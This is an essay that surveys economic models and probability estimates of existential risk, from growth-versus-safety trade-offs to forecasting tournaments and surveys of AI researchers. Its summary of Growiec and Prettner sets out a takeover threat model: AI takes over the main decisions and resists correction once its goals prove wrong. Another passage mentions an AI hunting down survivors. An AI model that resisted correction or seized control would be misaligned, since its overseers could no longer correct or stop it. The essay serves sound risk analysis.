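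Stopping forever is also very different from stopping for a while. At a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year, a ten-year pause adds about 1 percentage point of risk, which would be worth accepting if people used the time to make the next stage of development much safer. In the simple model they can't, because the danger at each level of technology is fixed. *Safe Stasis Fallacy* sensibly rejects the assumption that standing still is safe, while allowing that moving on may be more dangerous in a particular case.

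### When speed itself is dangerous

The argument so far covers only state risk. In the simplest case, transition risk doesn't depend on speed. If people will eventually run ten experiments, each with a 1 percent chance of ending civilization, the total chance is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6 percent, whether they take ten years or a hundred. Growing twice as fast doubles the hazard per year and halves the number of years, so the total would fall only if people gave up some of the experiments.

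Faster growth might raise the total risk. When several experiments run at once, nobody can learn from one before starting the next, and people make more mistakes when they hurry. If the yearly hazard rises with the square of the growth rate, doubling the speed quadruples the yearly hazard and halves the length of the transition, so the total transition risk doubles.

Real development probably involves both kinds of risk. Let the hazard per year be s + cg², where s is the state risk and c measures how dangerous haste is. Technology takes 1/g years to grow by a factor of about 2.7, so the cumulative hazard over that stretch is

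H = s/g + cg.

Slow growth makes the first term large, and fast growth makes the second large. Setting the derivative, −s/g² + c, to zero gives the safest growth rate, g = √(s/c). The table uses invented values of 0.1 percent a year for s and 0.4 for c.

| Growth rate | Years taken | State hazard, s/g | Hazard from speed, cg | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0.100 | 0.004 | 9.9% |
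| 2% | 50 | 0.050 | 0.008 | 5.6% |
| 5% | 20 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 3.9% |
| 10% | 10 | 0.010 | 0.040 | 4.9% |
| 20% | 5 | 0.005 | 0.080 | 8.1% |

The safest rate is above zero whenever there is any state risk, and Aschenbrenner and Trammell add in their December 2025 version that it "may easily be high". But it can still be lower than the actual rate. A world growing at 20 percent in the table would halve its risk by slowing to 5 percent. So it doesn't follow that slower progress is safer only under "extremely narrow conditions", as 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, concludes. The safest rate depends on the ratio of s to c, and nobody has measured either. Cutting the state risk by three-quarters would halve the safest rate.

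The effect of acceleration also depends on the kind of safety effort. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases protects against every biological experiment under way, so running the experiments at the same time spreads the cost. Protective equipment doesn't offer this saving because each laboratory needs its own. Aschenbrenner and Trammell find that good policy makes acceleration safer in a wider range of cases when safety efforts are shared, but they admit that their model exaggerates this effect and that the result for transition risk remains ambiguous.

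### The existential risk Kuznets curve

Faster growth lowers the chance of catastrophe only if the world will eventually become safe, and so far there is no reason to expect that. The time of perils hypothesis holds that risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives this period. Carl Sagan, Derek Parfit and Toby Ord have expressed versions of it. The philosopher David Thorstad complains that its supporters have mostly asserted it rather than argued for it, and Aschenbrenner and Trammell agree that they have defended it surprisingly little for such an important claim.

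Pollution often rises when a country industrializes and falls once people are rich enough to pay for clean air, a pattern economists call the environmental Kuznets curve. Existential risk might follow the same pattern, since safety is a luxury that people buy more of as they get richer. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* calls this change a "pivot to safety" and traces the idea to earlier work by the economist Charles Jones and to Aschenbrenner's first draft.

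The 2024 model has a planner, an imaginary decision-maker who weighs people's welfare over time. Technology sets the most that society could consume, A, and the planner chooses the share x that people actually consume. The rest goes to safety, either directly or through bans on profitable but risky activities. The hazard rate is proportional to A^α × x^β, so better technology raises it and consuming a smaller share lowers it. Aschenbrenner and Trammell assume that β is larger than α, which means that a society that put all its gains from technology into safety would become safer. For example, with α = 1 and β = 2, if technology doubles and consumption stays the same, x halves and the hazard rate changes by a factor of 2 × ¼, or one half.

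At first the planner spends nothing on safety because people are poor and extra consumption is worth a lot to them, and the hazard rises with technology. As people get richer, each gain in consumption matters less, and they have more to lose from an early end because their lives are better. Eventually the planner starts to give up some consumption for safety, and the hazard begins to fall. The prospect of faster growth later also encourages caution now, since it makes the future more valuable. This happens even if the planner cares little about the distant future.

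Whether the hazard falls fast enough depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number, γ. When γ is 1 (logarithmic utility), each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, so welfare has no upper limit. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so welfare stays below a finite limit however much consumption grows. In the model, lasting survival is possible only if γ is above 1. When γ is 1, the hazard falls towards zero in proportion to 1/t, where t is time, but this is too slow for H to stay finite. Most empirical estimates put γ above 1.

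In one illustration, Aschenbrenner and Trammell set growth at 2 percent, γ at 1.5 and today's hazard rate at about 0.1 percent a year. The hazard rate then rises for roughly 25 years before falling, and the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 65 percent. A sudden leap of ten years' progress would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. They chose the parameters to produce today's hazard rate and the date of the peak, so these figures are not forecasts.

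After the peak, the hazard falls in the long run by only 0.4 percent a year, so it takes more than 170 years to halve. Over 90 percent of the remaining risk comes after the peak. The "time of perils" in this example therefore lasts for centuries, longer than the name suggests.

Growth also has to stay fast. With the same parameters, survival is possible only if technology grows faster than the fifth power of time. Growth at the fourth power would not be enough, even if it continued forever. This is hard to achieve if physical limits eventually slow growth, as they would for Baum and colleagues' spacefaring civilization, whose size increases only with the cube of time.

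### Where the argument could fail

The model's result depends heavily on the planner. A century after the peak in the illustration, the planner would be giving up at least 70 percent of potential consumption for safety. No government has come close to this, and it is hard to imagine voters accepting it. Growth makes people safer in the model largely by bringing severe regulation sooner, so anyone who cites the model against regulation has misread it.

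If safety measures don't respond to growth, faster growth can greatly reduce the chance of survival. Suppose they improve only with time, as trust between rival countries might, so that the hazard rate is A/(1 + t)². If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, H is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14 percent. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, H is infinite and the chance is zero. Aschenbrenner and Trammell give a similar example and conclude that slowing down lowers total risk only if policy fails badly enough, and for long enough, to outweigh the benefits of growth. Such a failure is quite possible. They cite work by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley arguing that present spending on existential risk is far from optimal even for a planner with conventional priorities.

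Rivalry between countries could keep the risk high for a long time. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* argued that fear of conquest can drive countries to spend on war and dangerous technology however rich they become. The history of nuclear weapons supports this, since the United States was the world's richest country when it built its arsenal. People want more safety as they get richer, but a country that feels threatened may seek its own safety by building weapons that endanger everyone.

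Researchers also disagree about whether the danger comes from consumption or from technology itself. In Aschenbrenner's early model, risk rose with consumption and fell with spending on safety. Thorstad objected that the worst risks plausibly come from technology, according to Harris (2023), in *Summary*. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 3* partly defends the model by arguing that ideas in academic papers do no damage until somebody uses them. A civilization could, for example, know how to make nuclear weapons and never build any.

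This defence works for technologies that need large factories, but not for something like Bostrom's easy nukes, which a government couldn't reliably prevent even if it banned them. The 2024 model partly answers Thorstad's objection by letting technology raise the hazard directly. But the model's planner can still reduce the danger at a tolerable sacrifice, and a cheap weapon of mass destruction might make that impossible. Aschenbrenner's early draft had a similar limit, since even heavy spending on safety can't keep up if risk rises very rapidly with the size of the economy.

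Most arguments about slowing down today concern AI, but Aschenbrenner and Trammell state that their theorem applies only to accelerating all technologies at once, not to bringing some forward without the others. *AI acceleration*, from *Faster, Please!*, nevertheless argues from their result that slowing AI may be the biggest risk of all. AI might speed up vaccines and other protective technologies along with everything else, in which case faster AI would resemble a general acceleration. It might also arrive well before the means to control it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) studies the pacing of AI separately, treating the productivity of safety research as unknown.

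People who worry about existential risk can favor spending a larger share of resources on safety instead of slowing growth. Both those who think faster growth raises the total risk and those who think it lowers the risk can support this.

### How much extinction risk to accept for growth from AI

Even if general growth makes the world safer, a particular technology may offer great wealth but carry a one-time danger. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks when such a risk would be worth taking. The paper appeared in a journal as *The AI Dilemma* (2024).

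In Jones's simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year, and each year of using it carries a 1 percent chance of human extinction. Under these assumptions, people should keep using AI until a year of life is worth more than g/δ years of consumption, where g is the growth rate and δ is the yearly risk. Here g/δ is 10. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and yearly consumption is about $40,000 a person, so a year of life is now worth roughly 6 years of consumption, which is below the threshold.

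With log utility, the value of life rises so slowly that it reaches the threshold of 10 only after consumption has grown 55-fold. The planner therefore runs the AI for 40 years and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, the threshold falls to 5, which the value of life already exceeds, so the planner shuts the AI down at once. With γ at 2 and a yearly risk of 1 percent, the planner stops after four and a half years and accepts a total risk of about 4 percent. Jones made up the yearly risks, so the main lesson is how sharply the answer changes with the assumptions.

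His richer model assumes a one-time risk of extinction when people adopt AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The table gives the largest chance of extinction that the planner would accept.

| Curvature of utility, γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
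| 1.01 (almost log) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or more, even infinite wealth justifies little risk, because people who are already comfortable can gain only limited welfare from more consumption. Longer lives can justify more risk, because halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and the planner weighs those extra years directly against the years that extinction would destroy. Jones also points out that poor people have more to gain from growth, so they might reasonably accept gambles that rich people would refuse.

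If AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk shrinks towards zero as the planner gives more weight to later generations. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can exceed 90 percent, because every later generation benefits. That figure is partly due to faster population growth, since fewer people die while the birth rate stays the same. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births, doubling lifespans justifies a risk of up to 50 percent.

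Many people will find these numbers absurd, partly because, as Jones notes, his model treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Most people who study existential risk think extinction is much worse, and building that view into the model would lower the cutoffs. The model also leaves out the option of waiting while safety research reduces the danger.

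Another omission has the opposite effect, because Jones's model assumes that refusing AI is perfectly safe for humanity. Aschenbrenner and Trammell criticize this assumption in this line of research. If the world instead faced a 0.1 percent yearly risk of extinction from other causes, and successful AI would remove it, the acceptable risk in Jones's equations would roughly double, from 4.9 percent to nearly 10 percent, with γ at 2 and no gain in longevity.

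Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, allow for disasters that come later. They define transformative AI more narrowly than usual, as AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. Their tree of scenarios has four branches: whether such AI arrives (probability p₁), whether it takes over the main decisions (p₂), whether its goals conflict with human welfare from the start (p₃), and, if they don't, whether it resists correction when its goals later turn out to be wrong (p₄). The chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment is

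p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

If each probability is one half, the total is about 19 percent. On this account, explosive growth requires an AI takeover, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. Both the best and the worst outcomes therefore involve a takeover. Even a well-meaning AI could cause a disaster later, for example by pursuing growth with unforeseen side effects, or by breaking down after people had come to depend on it.

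In the paper's main case, γ is 1.5, the discount rate is 3 percent a year, and growth jumps from 1.75 to 30 percent. The planner would accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28 percent. If extinction were certain eventually, the planner would build the AI only if it happened at least 196 years after the takeover. If the risk of extinction kept rising with the logarithm of consumption, the planner would never build the AI.

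The 0.28 percent figure rests on a doubtful assumption about the value of life. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level. If people consume $40,000 a year, subsistence would be less than one dollar a year. With γ at 1.5, this ratio makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's model. With Jones's value, the same equations give a cutoff of about 16 percent.

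Growiec and Prettner's estimates of what people should pay for safety are more robust. With log utility, the planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction, and using Jones's value of life lowers this only to about 80 percent. The sacrifice is smaller than it sounds, because at 30 percent growth consumption would return to its starting level in about seven years. The planner would also pay at least 10 percent of consumption to remove much smaller risks. Growiec and Prettner compare these figures with actual spending on AI safety, which is close to zero as a share of the world economy, and conclude that the world invests far too little. Their case for spending more is convincing, but the right amount is harder to determine, because it depends on how much risk each dollar removes, and their calculation assumes that the spending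 eliminates the risk entirely.

Growiec and Prettner expect that in practice a few political leaders and heads of AI companies will make the decision, not a planner. These people may be unusually willing to gamble or may feel that competition leaves them no choice. Growiec and Prettner report that several of the executives have put the chance of disaster at around 10 to 25 percent. In Jones's table, risks of that size are too high for a planner with γ at 2 or 3 to accept unless AI also greatly lengthens human life.

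## Estimating the chance of catastrophes that have never happened

Jones's planner will accept some risk of extinction in return for faster growth, but applying that result requires a rough estimate of the risk. Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire from records of past fires, but humanity has never gone extinct, so no such records exist for extinction. Researchers have instead looked at how long humanity has survived, used scientific theory to work out whether a particular disaster could happen, and asked experts and skilled forecasters for their best guesses.

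### What humanity's survival can rule out

Our species has survived for at least 200,000 years, which would be unlikely if the natural risk of extinction were high. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used this record in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* to estimate an upper limit on that risk. Their method covers even natural dangers that nobody has thought of yet, because our ancestors faced those too. Adding up the risks from known dangers, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, would leave them out.

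At a constant hazard rate μ, the chance of surviving for t years is e^(−μt). If the yearly risk of human extinction had been 1 in 14,000, μt over 200,000 years would be about 14.3, and the chance of surviving that long would have been less than one in a million. At a yearly risk of 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been about one in ten, which is low but believable. Counting from an earlier date lowers the highest yearly risk that is plausible given our survival.

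| Starting point | Years survived | Yearly risk that leaves a 1 in 10 chance of surviving | Yearly risk that leaves a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Fossil in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

These are the chances of surviving if the risk were that high. To work out how likely the risk is to be that high, we also need a prior opinion about which risks are plausible. At odds of a million to one, almost any sensible prior leads to the same conclusion. At ten to one the prior matters more, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues describe the 1 in 87,000 ceiling as likely and the 1 in 14,000 ceiling as almost guaranteed.

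Our past survival may be poor evidence that the risk of extinction is low, because only a species that has survived can examine its record. If a thousand species like ours had arisen and all but one had died out, the members of the last one would still find that their own species had always survived. Statisticians call this an observer selection effect, because the evidence comes only from cases in which somebody is alive to collect it.

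Snyder-Beattie and colleagues answer by considering how long a species takes to become able to study its own past. If this depends on a chance step that takes a million years on average, and the risk of extinction is 1 in 1,000 a year, almost every such species dies out first. The few that succeed typically take the step after about 1,000 years, because most of those that needed longer went extinct before reaching it. Their scientists would look back on a record of about 1,000 years, so our record of 200,000 years is still evidence of low risk. In this model, correcting for the selection effect raises the strictest ceiling by a factor of only about 1.2, and the one-in-ten ceiling by a factor of less than 2.

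The answer fails if science can't develop early. If a species always needs 200,000 years to develop it, all observers will find a record at least that long, however dangerous their world is. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think this assumption is far too rigid. With a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, the chance of lasting 200,000 years is about two in a billion, so the objection works only if science is even less likely than that to develop early. They also point out that people in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. Making art requires far less knowledge than dating fossils, but the example suggests that the timetable wasn't fixed.

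Other species offer a separate check, since our existence didn't depend on their survival. The highest estimate for mammals that the paper collects is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, well under the ceiling. *Homo erectus* lasted over 1.7 million years. Asteroids at least 5 kilometres wide arrive about once every 6 million years. Supervolcanoes are the awkward case, because one recent estimate is that large eruptions happen once every 17,000 years, nearly as often as the loosest ceiling would allow for extinction. But most of these eruptions evidently don't kill everybody. The worst of the past 2 million years happened 74,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived before and after it.

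The ceiling applies only to dangers that have stayed the same or shrunk since prehistory. People have lived with nuclear weapons only since 1945. By the same formula, a yearly risk of 2.8 percent would have left a one-in-ten chance of surviving the 81 years since then. The standard that limits natural risk to 1 in 87,000 a year therefore can't rule out a nuclear risk that high, which would give humanity a 94 percent chance of extinction within a century. Technologies that don't exist yet have no record. We also can't learn much from the 200,000-year record about collapses that people survive without ever rebuilding, because for most of that time there was no civilization to lose.

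Snyder-Beattie and colleagues still conclude that human-made risks are probably larger than natural ones. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". If one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk of extinction in 1962 was more than four times their most cautious upper limit on the yearly risk from natural causes. They admit that this estimate is much more speculative than the rest of the paper, since it depends on Kennedy's impression and an assumed fraction.

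### Safety arguments that might be wrong

Before trying something new, scientists can check whether the laws of nature would allow it to cause a disaster. Bostrom recounts in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that the worry about igniting the atmosphere began in 1942 with the physicist Edward Teller. A fission bomb would be hotter than anything that had ever existed on Earth, and Teller wondered whether it could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse and release enough energy to make neighbouring nuclei fuse too. Robert Oppenheimer, who was leading the theoretical work on the bomb, took this seriously enough to have it checked. The calculations showed that hot air would radiate energy away faster than fusion could replace it, so any reaction would die out. The Trinity test went ahead in July 1945 and, as calculated, did not ignite the atmosphere.

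Nine years later, another calculation by American weapons scientists was badly wrong. They expected Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb tested on 1 March 1954, to yield about 6 megatons, within a range of 4 to 8, but it yielded 15. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains that the designers understood the physics but had left out of their model a reaction involving lithium-7, one of the bomb's ingredients. These were excellent scientists who knew how much was at stake, and a similar mistake in 1942 could have left nobody alive to correct it.

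Ord and colleagues turn this into a general point about safety reports. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the report's argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

A report can give only P(X|A), the chance of catastrophe if its argument holds. Suppose it puts that chance at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument has a serious flaw and, if it does, a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. The possible flaw then adds 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, to the risk. The total risk is therefore about a thousand times the report's estimate.

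Under the same assumptions, claiming a smaller probability barely changes the estimate. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of a chance below 10^−40 that the Large Hadron Collider would create a disastrous black hole. If 10^−40 replaces one in a billion in the formula, the answer is still about one in a million.

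Scientific arguments in general are probably flawed more often than one time in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and a paper can contain a serious error and never be retracted. Some errors are mistakes in calculation. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric. Other errors, as with Castle Bravo, are in the model. Errors in the underlying theory are the hardest to guard against. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactive decay was heating it from within.

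Particle colliders were a real test of the formula. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in the United States, some people feared that it would make a small clump of strange matter and so cause the disaster in Bostrom's Type-0 example. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have been causing similar and even more violent collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars we can see. But anything a cosmic ray produces on the Moon flies off at great speed, while head-on collisions in a machine could leave slow debris, which is more likely to react. A 1999 study therefore considered cosmic rays that hit each other in open space. Any dangerous clumps from those collisions would eventually slow down, end up inside new stars and make them explode, so the number of exploding stars that astronomers see limits how often clumps can form. The study put the risk at less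 than 2 in a billion per year of operation.

That argument takes about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent, far above the risk that the study was meant to measure. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Bostrom found that the wider case for its safety relied on the Earth's survival without correcting for observer selection. They repaired it with a model of when planets form. If such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed rather late. Their corrected limit on the risk was less than one in a trillion per year, so fixing the flaw did not reveal any danger. The episode supports the claim that expert safety arguments often contain mistakes, but it also shows that a mistaken argument can have a true conclusion.

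The later study of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider was stronger because it made three arguments, all of which would have to fail for a catastrophe to occur. Mangano and his colleague Steven Giddings first argued that any tiny black hole would evaporate at once. If one did not evaporate, it should also keep its electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced charged black holes that got stuck inside the Earth without harming it. If both arguments were wrong, stable and neutral black holes either would grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still observe.

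Ord and colleagues praised this approach but didn't think it settled the matter. If society would tolerate at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, then in a world of 6.5 billion people, the chance that the safety argument is flawed and disaster follows, P(X|not A)P(not A), must be below 1.5 in 10 million. Even if only one in 10,000 safety arguments of this quality were flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be under 0.15 percent. They thought it overconfident to assume a figure that low without further argument. The collider started up anyway and has done no harm, but that outcome would have been almost certain even if the risk had been one in a million.

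This reasoning depends on P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, which nobody has a good way to estimate. If that chance is one in a billion instead of one in a thousand, the correction becomes negligible. Critics worry that applying the formula would rule out even dropping a pencil, since no proof that a pencil is harmless can be perfect. Ord and colleagues reply that when there is no plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel. Colliders are a harder case because physicists had proposed mechanisms for disaster, although highly speculative ones. In practice, the formula is useful for deciding where to put effort. Once the claimed risk is very low, checking the argument independently does more good than calculating the risk more precisely.

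Allowing for possible flaws in a risk estimate makes little difference when the estimate is already high. An estimate of 10 percent would stay at about 10 percent. For engineered pandemics and AI, nobody has a theory from which to calculate the risk, so the published numbers come from judgment.

### Ord's estimates and the forecasting tournament

The best-known judgments come from the philosopher Toby Ord, whose 2020 book *The Precipice* put the total chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 6. The number made headlines, and the Australian politician Andrew Leigh later quoted it in a speech, according to *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (2023). The figure for natural risks below comes from AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020), and the others come from *The Precipice Revisited*, where Ord repeats them.

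| Source of risk | Ord's estimate for the next century |
|---|---|
| All natural risks | 1 in 10,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Total, including other and unforeseen risks | 1 in 6 |

The natural risk estimate is close to what the survival record of the genus *Homo* supports, since 1 in 870,000 a year is about 1 in 8,700 a century. The other estimates have much less evidence behind them. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning that the numbers are meant to show "the right order of magnitude". This imprecision matters for the total because more than half of it comes from AI. If the AI estimate were ten times too high, correcting it would lower the total from about 17 percent to 8.

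Ord reviewed his estimates in a talk in February 2024. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen, because emissions were heading for the lower half of the range scientists had considered and extreme warming looked less likely. He thought nuclear risk had risen, because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last major arms treaty between Russia and the United States was due to expire in 2026, and funding for work on arms control had collapsed. He saw many changes in the risks from pandemics and AI, but no clear direction. He didn't publish new numbers, since he had rounded the old ones so heavily that these changes would not alter them. In a later interview, The Generalist's *Existential risk and the future of humanity*, he still put the overall risk at roughly one in six.

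One person's estimates may reflect their temperament, so the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out what a large group would conclude after debating the risks. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 people took part, including 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who have a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. Participants worked through four stages, first alone and then in teams. The teams eventually combined experts with superforecasters and read one another's reasoning.

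The organizers could not reward anyone for correctly predicting extinction, so for the long-range questions they rewarded people for predicting other participants' forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring. They also offered rewards for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the human population to under 5,000. The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. The totals come from the organizers' post *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, and the AI figures come from publications by Hadshar and the institute.

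| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The superforecasters thought a catastrophe was about half as likely as the experts did, but extinction only a sixth as likely. Much of the disagreement was therefore about whether a disaster that killed hundreds of millions would go on to kill everybody. Both groups considered AI the most likely cause of extinction. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* suggests that this may be because an AI could deliberately hunt down survivors. It also notes that Ord's total is about 16 times the superforecasters' figure for extinction, but this exaggerates the gap because Ord's total covers every existential catastrophe, not just extinction.

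According to Longterm Wiki, few participants updated their forecasts after months of argument, and the gap between superforecasters and experts was widest on AI. Each side had a decent reason not to defer to the other. The superforecasters had good track records, but on questions that resolve within a year or two, and that skill may not carry over to events 80 years away. The experts knew more about the subject, but people who already fear a technology are more likely to make a career of studying its dangers. Most disagreements between forecasters end when the event happens or fails to happen, but these questions would not resolve before the tournament finished. When 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were worried about it tried again in the spring of 2023, they did not converge either.

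Participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts tended to give lower estimates of risk. This is only weak evidence for the lower estimates, because that skill reflects how well they understood the other participants. Both experts and superforecasters later underestimated how fast AI would improve, which makes either group's confidence about AI harder to trust.

### Surveys of AI researchers, and the numbers from 2026

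The largest body of opinion on AI comes from the people who build it. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading venues. They asked 1,321 of them for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent. Depending on the question's wording, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

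The mean was more than three times the median because a very worried minority pulled it up, which shows how divided the researchers were. The middle 90 percent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent. Someone who thinks every respondent is equally likely to be right should use the mean. We can't determine from the survey whether the mean or the median is the better guide.

Critics suspected that worried researchers were more likely to reply. Only 15 percent of those invited replied, which AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025, defends as normal for a survey this big. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95 percent of those who started the survey finished it, so few can have quit because of the questions about extinction. The best reply to the critics is that respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines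 also gave a median of 5 percent.

This makes it unlikely that activists inflated the result, but it is also a reason not to rely on it. If people who have barely considered a question give the same answer as everybody else, the answer may not reflect much expertise. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a smaller survey, likewise found that many AI experts had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety. Grace and colleagues' results are also somewhat inconsistent. The median rose to 10 percent when they asked about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by a failure to control AI, even though this can't be more likely than the same outcome from AI advances of every kind. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent, but the gap suggests that wording alone can double the result.

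Who is asked matters even more. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people attending a talk at Harvard answered a slightly altered version of the same question. Their average answer before the event was 50.5 percent. They had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, which probably explains much of the difference.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, presents the newest large set of expert forecasts, with separate estimates of the risk under slower and faster AI progress. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the organizers of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked experts how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of people within five years. If AI remains a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert put the chance at 1 percent by 2050 and 2 percent by 2100. If AI by 2030 matches or surpasses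 the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, the median estimates rose to 5 percent by 2050 and 10 percent by 2100.

Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before one killed a tenth of humanity. This disagreement is more useful than two percentages because people can observe how governments respond to smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage.

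Some surveys don't ask for probabilities. In October 2026, the publication Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers how plausible it was that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that about 30 percent called it very plausible and 8 percent called it not plausible at all. The question is easier to answer because "major risk" could mean almost anything, but that vagueness also makes the answers harder to use.

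AI systems give more uniform estimates than people do, but not better ones, because their consensus can form without any new evidence. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put Grace and colleagues' question to 241 language models. The median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers lay between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. More expensive models tended to give higher figures. Kauk warns against treating the answers as independent judgments, since the models were trained on much of what people have written about the question, probably including the surveys.

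The estimates that attracted most attention in 2026 came from individuals. In September, after a colleague resigned with a public warning, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade. He thought present chatbots posed little risk, but worried about superintelligence that emerges when AI systems improve themselves. The same month, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that a 10 percent chance within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", but added that nobody knows how to estimate it. International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, which collects these remarks, also quotes him describing such estimates as "just making a wild guess".

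These are personal judgments, and they cover a much shorter period than Ord's. A constant risk of 10 percent a decade would add up to about 65 percent over a century, compared with Ord's 10 percent for AI. The danger might be concentrated in a single transition and so not keep adding up, but Hubinger and Ord are still making different estimates, even though both mention 10 percent.

Other specialists reject this view. In *AI could possibly end humanity*, Broad and Metz quote Oren Etzioni, the founding head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, who would worry far more about a virus escaping from a laboratory than about an AI escaping. Another interviewee, Zack Korman, complains that people who have told themselves the same story about AI for over a decade now interpret every event through it. That could well be true of some of them, but it doesn't explain the median estimate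 of 5 percent among researchers who had hardly thought about the story.

### What rough probabilities are good for

In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) jokes that if all the considerations are too much to hold in your head, you can always make up a number. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2024, republished 2026) argues seriously that we are used to probabilities that come from a tested method, so we give a guess like 10 percent more authority than it deserves. If two people announced an 80 percent chance that aliens would land within ten years, the sensible response would be to ask for their evidence. The essay adds that governments owe citizens reasons for costly policies, and that an expert's feeling that the risk is about 10 percent is a weak reason.

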